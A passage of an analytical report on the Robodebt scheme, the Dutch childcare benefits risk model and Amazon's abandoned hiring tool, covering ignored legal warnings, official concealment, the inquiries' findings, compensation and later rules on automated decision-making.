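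In Australia, the Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it. Social Services staff gave the first warnings in November and December 2014, advising that averaging was hard to reconcile with a law based on fortnightly earnings. Also in 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Human Services branch that devised the scheme, was concerned that nobody had tested it, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

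Social Services repeated its objection throughout January and February 2015, according to the lawyers' journal LSJ. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a minute in which officials told him the scheme would need a change in the law. He agreed that the two departments should work on that change.

Five weeks later Cabinet's budget committee approved the scheme with no such change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reconstructed what happened in between. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Malisa Golightly, her counterpart at Human Services, that the way of calculating income could not change without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for the proposal, assured two of Wilson's officials that a revised version would not use averaging. Although the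 scheme stayed the same, he then removed the references to averaging from the budget proposal and added the sentence "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated."

A careful reader could have worked out from the numbers that averaging was still in the plan. The proposal envisaged about 867,000 cases over three years, roughly ten times as many as staff could investigate by hand, and the forecast savings depended on averaging the income of everyone who did not reply. Several of Wilson's staff realised this, and until shortly before the committee met on 25 March they kept saying that the law might have to change. They then accepted, or stopped contesting, the argument that averaging the income of people who did not reply was the same in principle as officers' earlier use of averaging as a last resort. Nobody obtained a new legal opinion to support that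 view.

Wilson had another chance in late 2015, when the government wanted to extend the scheme to more years of income. Murray Kimber, one of the officials Withnell had assured, asked her whether they should warn the minister that the law might need to change. By her own account, she said no, because "the Government wants to do it".

The anti-corruption investigators found that none of the four Human Services managers most involved in designing the scheme, including Golightly and Withnell, properly understood the provisions on fortnightly income. They relied on a policy guide and on what the department had always done. They did not properly involve their own lawyers, and the lawyers who had spotted the problem worked for the other department.

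### The legal review that Human Services decided against

By the end of 2016 the press and legal critics were questioning whether the debts were accurate and lawful. In early January 2017 Barry Jackson, who was standing in for Kathryn Campbell as head of Human Services, asked for advice on the scheme's legal basis. The department's lawyers spent a week drafting it. An early version recommended asking the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, for an opinion, but the recommendation was gone from the version that reached Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, on 16 January.

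Five days later, with a class action in prospect, Musolino told Golightly that she did not believe the department had any legal advice, internal or external, on the whole process. By then the scheme had been running for about a year and a half, at first manually. On 23 January Musolino recommended a complete legal review if the department wanted assurance. Golightly had already written that she was not sure she wanted to "scare the horses" by going outside the department, and she turned the review down. The anti-corruption investigators thought this was the most likely reason the department did not get an independent opinion at the time.

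A departmental lawyer explained that the legal division sought outside advice only when the part of the department running a programme asked for it. The managers whose scheme was in doubt therefore decided whether outside lawyers would examine it. The Royal Commission judged the in-house lawyers of both departments "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*).

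Human Services paused the online system that January to make improvements. The changes addressed people's experience of the process, such as how hard it was to use, but left averaging in place.

Recipients who complained publicly also faced suspicion. In January 2015 Morrison cast himself as a "welfare cop". Two years later, during the controversy, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems. The Royal Commission, quoted by Beach, called this an abuse of power and found that it undermined the credibility of people's complaints.

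A legal review that January would have come early enough to protect most of the people affected. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government pointed out that the scheme targeted most of these people after early 2017. The version that began then led to 681,292 reviews.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into Robodebt in January 2017 and planned to examine its legal basis. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked the Department of Social Services for any legal advice it had on income averaging. The department's lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful, but on 24 January 2017 they advised that it was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that the 2017 advice was wrong and that the lawyer had written it under pressure.

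On the morning of 23 February an official drafted a reply that mentioned both opinions. The version Social Services sent that afternoon mentioned only the favourable one. Wilson conceded to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she had probably made the change or ordered it. On 24 February the Ombudsman's office asked specifically for the earlier advice, so it evidently knew the advice existed. Social Services supplied it on 1 March and said that Human Services had changed the scheme in response to the 2014 objection. Human Services had made no such change, and the investigators found that Wilson knew the explanation was misleading when she approved it.

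On 7 April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. The Royal Commission found that Social Services had helped to obtain this report by deception.

Deception cannot be the whole explanation, though. In an appendix to a draft of 10 March, the Ombudsman's own lawyers set out the defects of the averaging method and concluded that the law did not authorise it. Someone cut the appendix before publication, and the anti-corruption investigators found no explanation for this. The report published four weeks later reached the wrong conclusion. The Royal Commission was dismayed both by "dishonesty and collusion" and by the failure of the Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal to act as checks, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

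### The report that PwC never delivered

In February 2017 Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC to examine how the scheme worked. On 4 May PwC gave Jason McNamara, a manager in the department, a printed draft of its report, and on 22 May it presented slides to Tudge. PwC never delivered the final report that the contract required, although the department paid the rest of the fee.

According to the Royal Commission, the draft showed that the scheme had failed, that it would miss its savings target and that a significant share of its debts were wrong. The commissioner inferred that Campbell had stopped the report to protect the department's reputation and her own. McNamara told the anti-corruption investigators that the slides contained the same criticisms and that the department was worried about leaks and freedom-of-information requests. The investigators thought only Golightly or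 Campbell was likely to have decided to stop the report.

If McNamara is right about the slides, the minister learned of the wrong debts in May 2017. Withholding the report would then have kept the information from the public, and perhaps the rest of the government, but not from the minister, who could have acted on it.

### Tribunal rulings that ended one debt at a time

A recipient who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, two days before the date of the Ombudsman's draft, Terry Carney ruled there that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. He made four more such rulings that year. The tribunal held its first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions.

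Human Services could have appealed to the second level, where the cases would have become public, but it never did. It cancelled or recalculated each disputed debt and kept averaging for everyone else. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts that relied on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible after the change of government, gave the first figure as 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On either count the department lost nearly four in five cases, and the Royal Commission found that the decisions in the department's favour had not considered the relevant law. Shorten added that in more than 500 cases the government's lawyers had never argued that any law supported the method.

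At the average debt of roughly A$4,070, losing all 431 cases without appealing would have cost the government about A$1.75 million, one-thousandth of what it claimed through the scheme. Losing a single public appeal could have put the whole amount at risk. A department that believed in its legal position would have had good reason to appeal, because a win would have settled the question.

The manager of the Human Services appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read the key ruling or the 2014 legal advice. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she said that a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is fewer than three a month each, and the department needed only one person to notice that the same objection kept recurring.

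In September 2017, after almost 40 years of service, Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. In hindsight Carney was pleased, because he was free to criticise the scheme in public sooner. His 2018 article in a law journal and another tribunal ruling led Social Services to consult Clayton Utz, a private law firm. In a draft that August, the firm advised that the method was not permissible.

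Social Services neither finalised the draft nor acted on it. The Royal Commission thought the department should at least have sent the question straight to the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who did not give an opinion until September 2019. In the 19 months from January 2017, four documents that might have ended the scheme remained drafts: the recommendation to seek an outside opinion, the Ombudsman's appendix, the PwC report and the Clayton Utz advice. Officials would have found final versions harder to ignore, and critics could have asked for them by name.

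### Two inquiries, different conclusions

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. The new agency decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After complaints, the agency's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner who had no part in the first decision then investigated, holding 35 days of private hearings, and published the results in 2026.

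| Person | Royal Commission's finding | National Anti-Corruption Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services manager | Deliberately misled Cabinet's budget committee | Corrupt conduct: deliberately misled Social Services. It was not satisfied that he meant to mislead Cabinet |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman in the replies of February and March 2017, but not at a first meeting in January |
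| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Cleared: she believed the account she gave |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | Cleared |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knew that Cabinet was being misled, halted the legal advice in 2017 and stopped the PwC report | Cleared: she did not intentionally mislead Cabinet, and there was too little evidence that she halted the advice |
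| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Let Cabinet be misled by not making an obvious inquiry, possibly dishonestly | Cleared: he relied on his department, as ministers are expected to |

Some of the differences arose because the Royal Commission could criticise any failure of duty, while the anti-corruption investigators had to decide whether each person had been dishonest. The investigators stressed that serious maladministration often falls short of corruption. They agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme.

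The investigators thought Withnell's colleagues might have persuaded him by late February 2015 that the law did not need to change. If so, he had lied to Social Services about the averaging but not to Cabinet about the law. They thought Golightly's demands had probably worn him down. Golightly has since died, so neither inquiry could question her about the decisions that witnesses attributed to her.

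The case for clearing Halbert is strong. She took over responsibility for the scheme at Social Services shortly before Christmas 2016 and had nothing to cover up from 2015. She had to reconstruct the department's change of mind from old emails and a colleague's recollections.

The investigators also reasoned that officials as senior as Campbell and Halbert, with unblemished records, were unlikely to risk their careers on a deception. This argument deserves less weight than they gave it, because they also found that Withnell, whose career they described as long and distinguished, had deceived another department.

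The two inquiries also disagreed about Morrison. In February 2015 he signed a minute warning him that the law would have to change, and a month later he took a proposal to Cabinet that involved no change to the law. The Royal Commission held that he should have asked why. In its view, Wilson would have told him that Human Services had dropped averaging, and Morrison would have seen the contradiction because he understood that the proposal still relied on it.

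The anti-corruption investigators replied that Morrison's was one of 51 social services proposals in that budget, and that ministers have to trust their departments' final advice. They thought that if he had asked, Social Services would have told him that it now better understood how the scheme complied with the law, and that he could reasonably have accepted this. But they also found that Wilson believed at the time that averaging had been dropped, so she would have given that answer only if she had consulted Kimber first. The Royal Commission's account of that hypothetical conversation is simpler. This does not show that Morrison was dishonest, and the investigators accepted his evidence that he saw no relevant inconsistency between the two documents.

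Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution as a result of the investigation. They made their most important admissions in hearings whose evidence prosecutors cannot use against them, and the investigators judged that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### Concealment or incompetence

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, he called the scheme a massive failure of public administration. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He cited the saying that, given a choice between a conspiracy and "a stuff-up (even a massive one)", one should usually choose the stuff-up.

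Murphy had not seen many of the documents the Royal Commission later made public. Beach, who had access to them in 2026, wrote that the scheme's authors and promoters had acted "in contumelious disregard of individual rights", meaning with open contempt for them. The new settlement covered a claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove it, the victims would have had to show that particular officials knew the scheme was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both. Beach thought the claim was stronger for the period from 2017 than for 2015. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on it.

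Incompetence explains much of what happened in 2015. Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, the staff who first proposed the scheme, honestly believed that it was a version of existing practice, and both inquiries accepted this. But the objection from Social Services lost its force partly because Withnell misled that department. By 2017 it is much harder to attribute the scheme's survival to ignorance. Golightly could avoid asking whether averaging was lawful without knowing that it was unlawful, and someone who declines to ask because the answer might be unwelcome is at least close to reckless indifference.

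Wilson misled the Ombudsman to hide an earlier failure, so both of the explanations that Murphy's saying treats as alternatives apply to her case. The investigators found that she feared the consequences if it emerged that she had let the scheme through without making sure it was lawful. Many other officials simply did not pass on what they knew, and a few misled others, but this does not amount to a single plan shared by everyone involved.

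### The Dutch parents, the memo and the press

Dutch parents had less chance of winning in court than Robodebt recipients. Until October 2019 the highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the benefits office's view that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small mistake. Each ruling against a parent on that point therefore strengthened the rule. The court conceded in 2021 that it had kept to this strict reading for too long.

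Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents who had all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The benefits office had stopped their benefits in 2014 after a group investigation. Because she had many such clients, she could see that the office was treating them all alike, which was hard for a parent to see from a single case. The highest court eventually ruled against the office in one of these cases. On 13 March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly towards the parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice.

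On 9 August that year the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families, calling their treatment disproportionately harsh. Four months earlier the Australian Ombudsman had reached the opposite conclusion about Robodebt. Both operators continued regardless. The Dutch Ombudsman could recommend a remedy but not impose one, so even an accurate report did not stop the office's practices.

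From 2018, the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported on the affair, while the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept pressing the ministry for information. When parents asked for their own files in late 2019, the tax authority sent them pages with most of the text blacked out. Palmen's memo became public only in the autumn of 2020, more than three years after she wrote it. In late 2024 she became the state secretary in charge of compensating the victims.

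These warnings were about group investigations and the harsh recovery of debts, not the risk classification model. Parents did not know that a model had scored them, so critics attacked the parts of the process they could see. The deputy ombudsman's doubt in 2013 did concern the model, but the tax authority kept the nationality indicator for another five years. The model came under scrutiny only because journalists who were already investigating the debts reported on the tax authority's use of nationality, which led the data protection authority to investigate in 2019.

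### Amazon's attempts at repair

At Amazon, the specialists who found the fault worked on the tool themselves, so they did not have to persuade a court or another department. They tried to repair the tool, and the project continued for more than a year after the discovery, even though editing out particular terms could not guarantee a fair result.

Trying to repair an experimental tool is reasonable if nobody relies on it, but trying to repair a system that is already sending people debts is much harder to defend. In 2017, Human Services treated Robodebt as a programme with operational problems, and the department could cite its improvements while the unlawful calculation continued.

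Amazon could also abandon its tool without much embarrassment. It had announced nothing and promised no savings, and around a dozen people worked on the project. The Australian government had put Robodebt's savings in its budget, and ministers had defended the scheme in public. Stopping also became more expensive with every debt the department collected. In March 2015 the government would have given up only forecast savings, but by late 2019 it had to repay about A$751 million.

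## What stopped each system, and the rules written since

The Australian government, the Dutch benefits office and Amazon each shut down their systems without an order from a regulator or court. Each could have stopped at any time, but did so only when continuing had become harder than stopping. The Australian government was facing lawsuits, the Dutch office was under investigation, and Amazon's tool did not work.

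### How Robodebt ended

After its 2017 pause, the department kept using averaging, and it took lawsuits to stop the scheme for good. Unlike a tribunal ruling, which settled one person's debt, a Federal Court judgment would have set out the law for everyone's. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide.

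Deanna Amato, who had worked for half the tax year and studied for the rest, brought the next case a few months later. The department had taken her tax refund to pay the debt. It wiped her debt too, but her lawyers also claimed interest on the money it had held, so the court still had a dispute over a small sum to decide. While the case was pending, the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that an average alone could not establish a debt.

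In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. That week, on 19 November, the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on behalf of Katherine Prygodicz and others. On 27 November the Federal Court declared the demand against Amato invalid. The government had agreed to the order, conceding that the averaged figure could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money.

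In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), two ministers of the next government wrote that Robodebt ended in mid-2020 because the Federal Court had found it unlawful. But the court's order concerned one person's debt, and the earlier government had announced the change before the court made the order. The ministers' denial that their predecessors simply changed their minds is better supported. The earlier government had known of the legal doubts for years and acted when it was about to lose publicly in court.

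There is also a case for dating Robodebt's end to mid-2020. The November 2019 announcement covered new debts, but the agency kept collecting old ones while staff sorted through them. The government did not promise refunds until 29 May 2020.

### How the Dutch model ended

The Dutch system ended in stages. In October 2019, the highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law. The benefits office then stopped the model's monthly runs, and in July 2020 it stopped using the remaining scores. The data protection authority published its finding of discrimination the same month, after an investigation of more than a year.

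The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for its register of fraud signals. The tax authority had stopped using both long before it was fined. The fines moved money from one part of the state to another, and were tiny compared with the cost of compensating the families.

The government resigned on 15 January 2021, about a month after a parliamentary committee published a report on the scandal, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The resignation did not stop the model, which was already out of use. An election was due in March in any case. The ministers stayed on as caretakers, and Mark Rutte, the prime minister, went on to lead the next government.

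### How Amazon's project ended

Amazon's executives disbanded the team because they had lost hope for the project, according to Dastin's sources. They didn't need permission from anyone or have to answer to anyone outside the company. Amazon kept a much reduced version of the system for simple chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. One source told Dastin that Amazon had formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, with a focus on diversity.

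Amazon's stop was the quickest and probably the most complete of the three, but also the least informative, since the company published no account of what had gone wrong. Other employers building similar tools could not learn from the failure until the press reported it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the new team avoided the same mistake.

### Repaying the victims of Robodebt

The government first expected to refund about A$721 million to 373,000 people. The refunds returned what the department had taken but did not compensate people for the loans, sold cars or illness that the debts had caused. The class action sought that compensation, at first through claims of unjust enrichment and negligence.

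A court approved the first settlement, of about A$112 million, in June 2021, and in 2022 the government distributed the money to people from whom the department had recovered money. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal after the deadline, arguing that no judge who had seen those documents would have approved so small a sum. The parties reached a new agreement after mediation in July 2025. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the old orders, with the consent of both sides, and approved the new settlement.

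It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. People can take a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment, with these fixed amounts:

| Person's situation | Fixed payment | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The department took money for a debt based wholly on averaging, or took more than a later recalculation justified | A$1,750 | Not needed |
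| The department claimed an averaged debt but took nothing, or took no more than the recalculated debt | A$1,000 | Needed |
| The debt rested on income details the person had supplied after a letter | None | Not eligible |
| The person became mentally ill after a close relative's death to which a Robodebt contributed | None | Individual assessment only |

Claimants who choose an individual assessment can receive up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for some other non-financial harm. Aggravated damages have no cap. The fixed payment suits someone who no longer has the documents to prove a loss from 2016, but it is less than half the average Robodebt.

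The A$475 million is a maximum, and Beach ordered that any money left at the end go back to the government. A company that financed the litigation receives A$35 million of the total. People had to register by 15 May 2026 to be considered. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. The firm expects to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, so someone who received a letter in 2016 may wait twelve years.

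### Compensating the Dutch families

The Australian department could refund every averaged debt by the same rule, but the Dutch government had to establish what had happened to each family, which has been slow and expensive. It had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and budgeted €11.3 billion in total, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to members of parliament. DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026) put the spending at more than €9 billion in May 2026. The official figure is safer, because the higher one would mean the government had spent over €2 billion in less than five months, after averaging little more than €1 billion a year.

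Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000. After their full assessment, about 60 per cent received exactly that and the rest received more. The average was about €40,400. These payments came to just over €1.7 billion, a quarter of what the operation had cost. The government also pays further damages to people who can show greater losses, settles families' debts, offers other support and funds the organisation that does all this.

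The €6.9 billion in the Dutch case comes to roughly €158,000 for each of the 43,753 recognised victims, although some of the money went to other people and to administration. The Australian refunds and settlements together come to about A$3,300 for each person with a debt. The Dutch families had lost far larger sums, and many had lived for years with consequences that no refund could reverse.

The government's first decisions about who was a victim were often wrong. A quick test turned away 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, whom officials recognised only after a full assessment. Courts gave the recovery organisation a deadline to decide a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. At the end of 2025 it still had 8,703 objections to deal with.

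The cabinet wants to offer every eligible parent further compensation by the end of 2027. By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had applied, and about 3,300 had a result. Many chose a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, which hears each parent's story before setting an amount. In September 2026 the foundation was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). That target implies a backlog of around 10,000 claims, which would take until the middle of 2029 to clear at the September pace.

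The ministry had hoped more parents would use its own website, where they can receive an offer after about a month. The foundation takes three times as long, but four in five parents choose it, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Families whom the state wrongly accused of fraud may well prefer to have someone outside the ministry listen to them.

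On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm suffered by the children of a victim of the childcare benefits scandal, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a list of questions that three members of parliament put to the state secretary. If other courts follow the ruling, the government may owe damages to many more children.

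### What each month of Robodebt cost

The department wrongly recovered about A$751 million under Robodebt between July 2015 and November 2019. If that total is spread evenly over those 52 months, each month of delay in stopping the scheme cost roughly A$14.4 million, taken from about 7,300 additional people.

The table applies this rate to three earlier moments at which the government could have stopped.

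| If the scheme had ended | Months avoided | Money not taken, at an even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before it began, when Cabinet considered it | 52 | A$751 million |
| At the start of 2017, by making the pause permanent | 34 | A$491 million |
| At the end of August 2018, after the Clayton Utz draft | 14 | A$202 million |

The actual rate was uneven. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the online programme produced 220,439 reviews before 2017, the version that followed produced 681,292, and another that began in October 2018 produced 247,459. About 81 per cent of these reviews came after the start of 2017. If the money was proportional to the number of reviews, the government took about A$607 million in the last 34 months, or A$17.9 million a month, compared with A$8 million a month before that.

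This second estimate may overstate the later share, because the early count is for the online programme and may leave out manual reviews from 2015 and 2016. But the department often collected a debt in instalments long after the review, so repayments came in later than the reviews did. Either way, ending the scheme in January 2017 instead of pausing it would probably have spared people about half a billion dollars in repayments.

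Refunds later cancelled much of that loss, but the government also had to pay for the harm. The two settlements total up to A$660.5 million, or A$12.7 million for each month the scheme ran, on top of the refunds. A similar figure can't be calculated for the Dutch model, because nobody has separated the debts that began with its selections from those that began with other checks.

### Australia's response to the Royal Commission

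The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations specifically about automation in its *Report* (2023). In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It also said that people affected by a decision should have a clear way to seek a review, departments should explain on their websites in plain language how the process works, and outside experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and ease of use.

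In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle and committed to the legal framework. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the framework from November 2024 to January 2025, but by the end of 2025 it had not become law, and the government had not set up the audit body. From 10 December 2026 the Privacy Act will require agencies and companies to disclose in their privacy policies any use of personal information in programs that make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people. This is much less than the Royal Commission asked for, because a privacy policy need not contain the programs' actual rules.

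Even the full version of these two recommendations might not have ended Robodebt. Critics understood averaging by the end of 2016, so publishing the formula would have told them little. The audit body in 17.2 could examine a system but not stop it, and the list of what it would examine does not mention lawfulness.

Other recommendations, which do not mention software, fit the case better. Departments would have to state in budget proposals whether a change in the law is needed, and attach any legal advice on that point. In 2015 this would have shown Cabinet the written doubts of the Social Services lawyers. A department that receives draft legal advice would have three months to have it finalised or record why it had not. Social Services would have had to do this with the Clayton Utz draft by about November 2018, ten months before the Solicitor-General gave his opinion.

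The new tribunal would publish its first-level decisions on social security when they involve significant points of law. Under such a rule, Carney's 2017 rulings would have been public. Department heads would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. All of these rules make it harder to keep a warning private, but they still leave the decision with the operator, which could record a reason for ignoring the advice and carry on. Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day.

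The government declined one of Holmes's proposals, which was to repeal the rule that exempts Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests and keep them confidential only where there was a specific public interest in doing so. It replied that ministers need to argue freely in private. That concern is reasonable for records of discussion, but much weaker for a budget proposal that leaves out a legal problem.

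### The Dutch register and the call to stop profiling

The Dutch government keeps a public register of the algorithms that public bodies use. The register is incomplete because it depends on those bodies to register their systems voluntarily and classify them correctly, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by a state commission (the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) that the government set up partly because of the benefits scandal. The childcare model would have appeared in such a register only if the benefits office had chosen to enter it.

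Researchers who interviewed public service providers in 2025 found that some were unsure what counts as automated risk selection, so they may not recognise all of their own tools as such. The study came out of advice the data protection authority gave in October 2024. European law restricts decisions made entirely by machine, but the authority considered that software which only picks files for staff to examine falls outside that restriction under five conditions. The home affairs ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) reports the researchers' findings in its reply to the study, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The table compares them with what is known about the childcare model.

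| Condition | Childcare benefits model | Organisations interviewed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for discrimination before use and deal with it | The tax authority did not assess the risks to human rights | First steps, not yet routine |
| Repeat the test regularly | No proper examination of the model's whole output until late 2019 | First steps, not yet routine |
| A person makes a meaningful decision before any legal effect | Staff decided each case without seeing the score | Staff always decide |
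| Selection has no other significant effects | Selected families waited for their money, and officials reused the scores | Interviewees said they neither keep nor share the selections |
| The person can learn of the selection if a decision follows | Staff could not tell parents why they had been picked | Decisions do not mention it |

The study was small, and the ministry warned against generalising from it. Even so, the organisations did best on the condition that the old benefits office had arguably also met, and worst on the conditions it had failed. Staff who decide each file fairly cannot see that the files come mostly from one group, so testing for discrimination matters more than having a person make the decision.

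The state commission wanted to go much further. In May 2026 it called on the government to stop its existing data-driven profiling, which sorts citizens into groups by shared characteristics or behaviour, and to limit any further spread. It argued that the models learn from records shaped by earlier selective checks, that people often do not know they have been profiled, and that evidence of any benefit is frequently missing. It proposed checking people at random or checking everybody instead. If the government insisted on profiling, the commission said, it should have to prove that the methods did not discriminate, directly or indirectly.

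In its reply to the study a month later, the ministry argued that the tools let organisations direct limited staff to the files that need attention, and that organisations with very large caseloads regard them as essential. That is a strong argument against checking everyone. The benefits office examined about 26,000 childcare applications chosen by the model over roughly six years, when hundreds of thousands of households received the benefit at any one time.

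The efficiency argument is weaker when the alternative is random checks, which would have needed no more staff. The same number of checks, spread at random over 583,000 households, would have given each household a less than 1 per cent chance of being checked each year. Random checks would have found fewer errors if the model predicted errors better than chance, but the office never tested whether it did. Without that test, it is hard to claim that efficiency justifies the unequal burden.

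In its final report of 8 June, the commission concluded that the government had not sufficiently carried out the earlier recommendations, according to NL Times' *State commission* (2026). The commission also repeated the call to end data-driven profiling, according to Advalvas' *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026). The second article's title refers to DUO, the student grants agency, whose fraud checks had fallen mainly on students with a migration background.

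The government has not yet accepted or rejected the call, and public bodies can go on using the tools in the meantime. In June the ministry wrote that it took the concerns extremely seriously and would respond separately. On 2 July the minister, Pieter Heerma, said the response would instead be part of a later reply to the whole final report, and he could not say when that would come, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). The ministry's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026), sent to parliament five months after the call, still dealt with planning the reply.

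### A voluntary test for discrimination

The state commission also developed a discrimination test, in which a public body spends four group sessions looking for ways its own procedures could treat people unfairly because of their background. Parliament wanted every public service provider to use it. In May 2026 Heerma decided to keep it voluntary. He argued that the test was too new, that making it compulsory could weaken its effect, and that some organisations already had equivalent tools. The ministry will spend more than €4.3 million between 2026 and 2030 to encourage its use, including on a support team with a four-year assignment.

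About 40 public bodies used the test in its first six months, according to DutchNews. That is a fair start, but the figure does not show how many of them found problems or changed anything. Heerma's worry that a compulsory test would become a box-ticking exercise is plausible, but the organisations most willing to take a voluntary one are probably not those with the most problems to find.

### The European Union's AI Act

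The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems for hiring, and those that public authorities use to decide on benefits, as high-risk. Suppliers must collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their working life. Organisations that use them must monitor them and suspend use if they have reason to think a system poses a serious risk.

Suppliers must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A supplier must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The authorities can order a supplier to correct or withdraw a system, a power that no outside body used in any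 of the three cases.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The monitoring and reporting duties apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they start on the same dates. Public authorities that already use such a system have until August 2030 to comply, unless the system changes significantly before then. So there is no evidence yet of whether the duties work.

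The EU AI Act would have treated the three systems differently, even if all of them had been used in Europe. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. The Dutch model, which learned its weights from past cases, would very likely have counted as high-risk. Amazon's tool would have been high-risk once recruiters used it, but the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes into use, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate anyone.

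The 15-day limit also depends on the supplier noticing an incident and connecting it to the system. For most of the time the Dutch model was in use, the benefits office would have had no incidents to report because it had not looked for any.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the longest-running law aimed at tools like Amazon's. It forbids employers to use automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Fines are up to US$500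 for a first violation and up to US$1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

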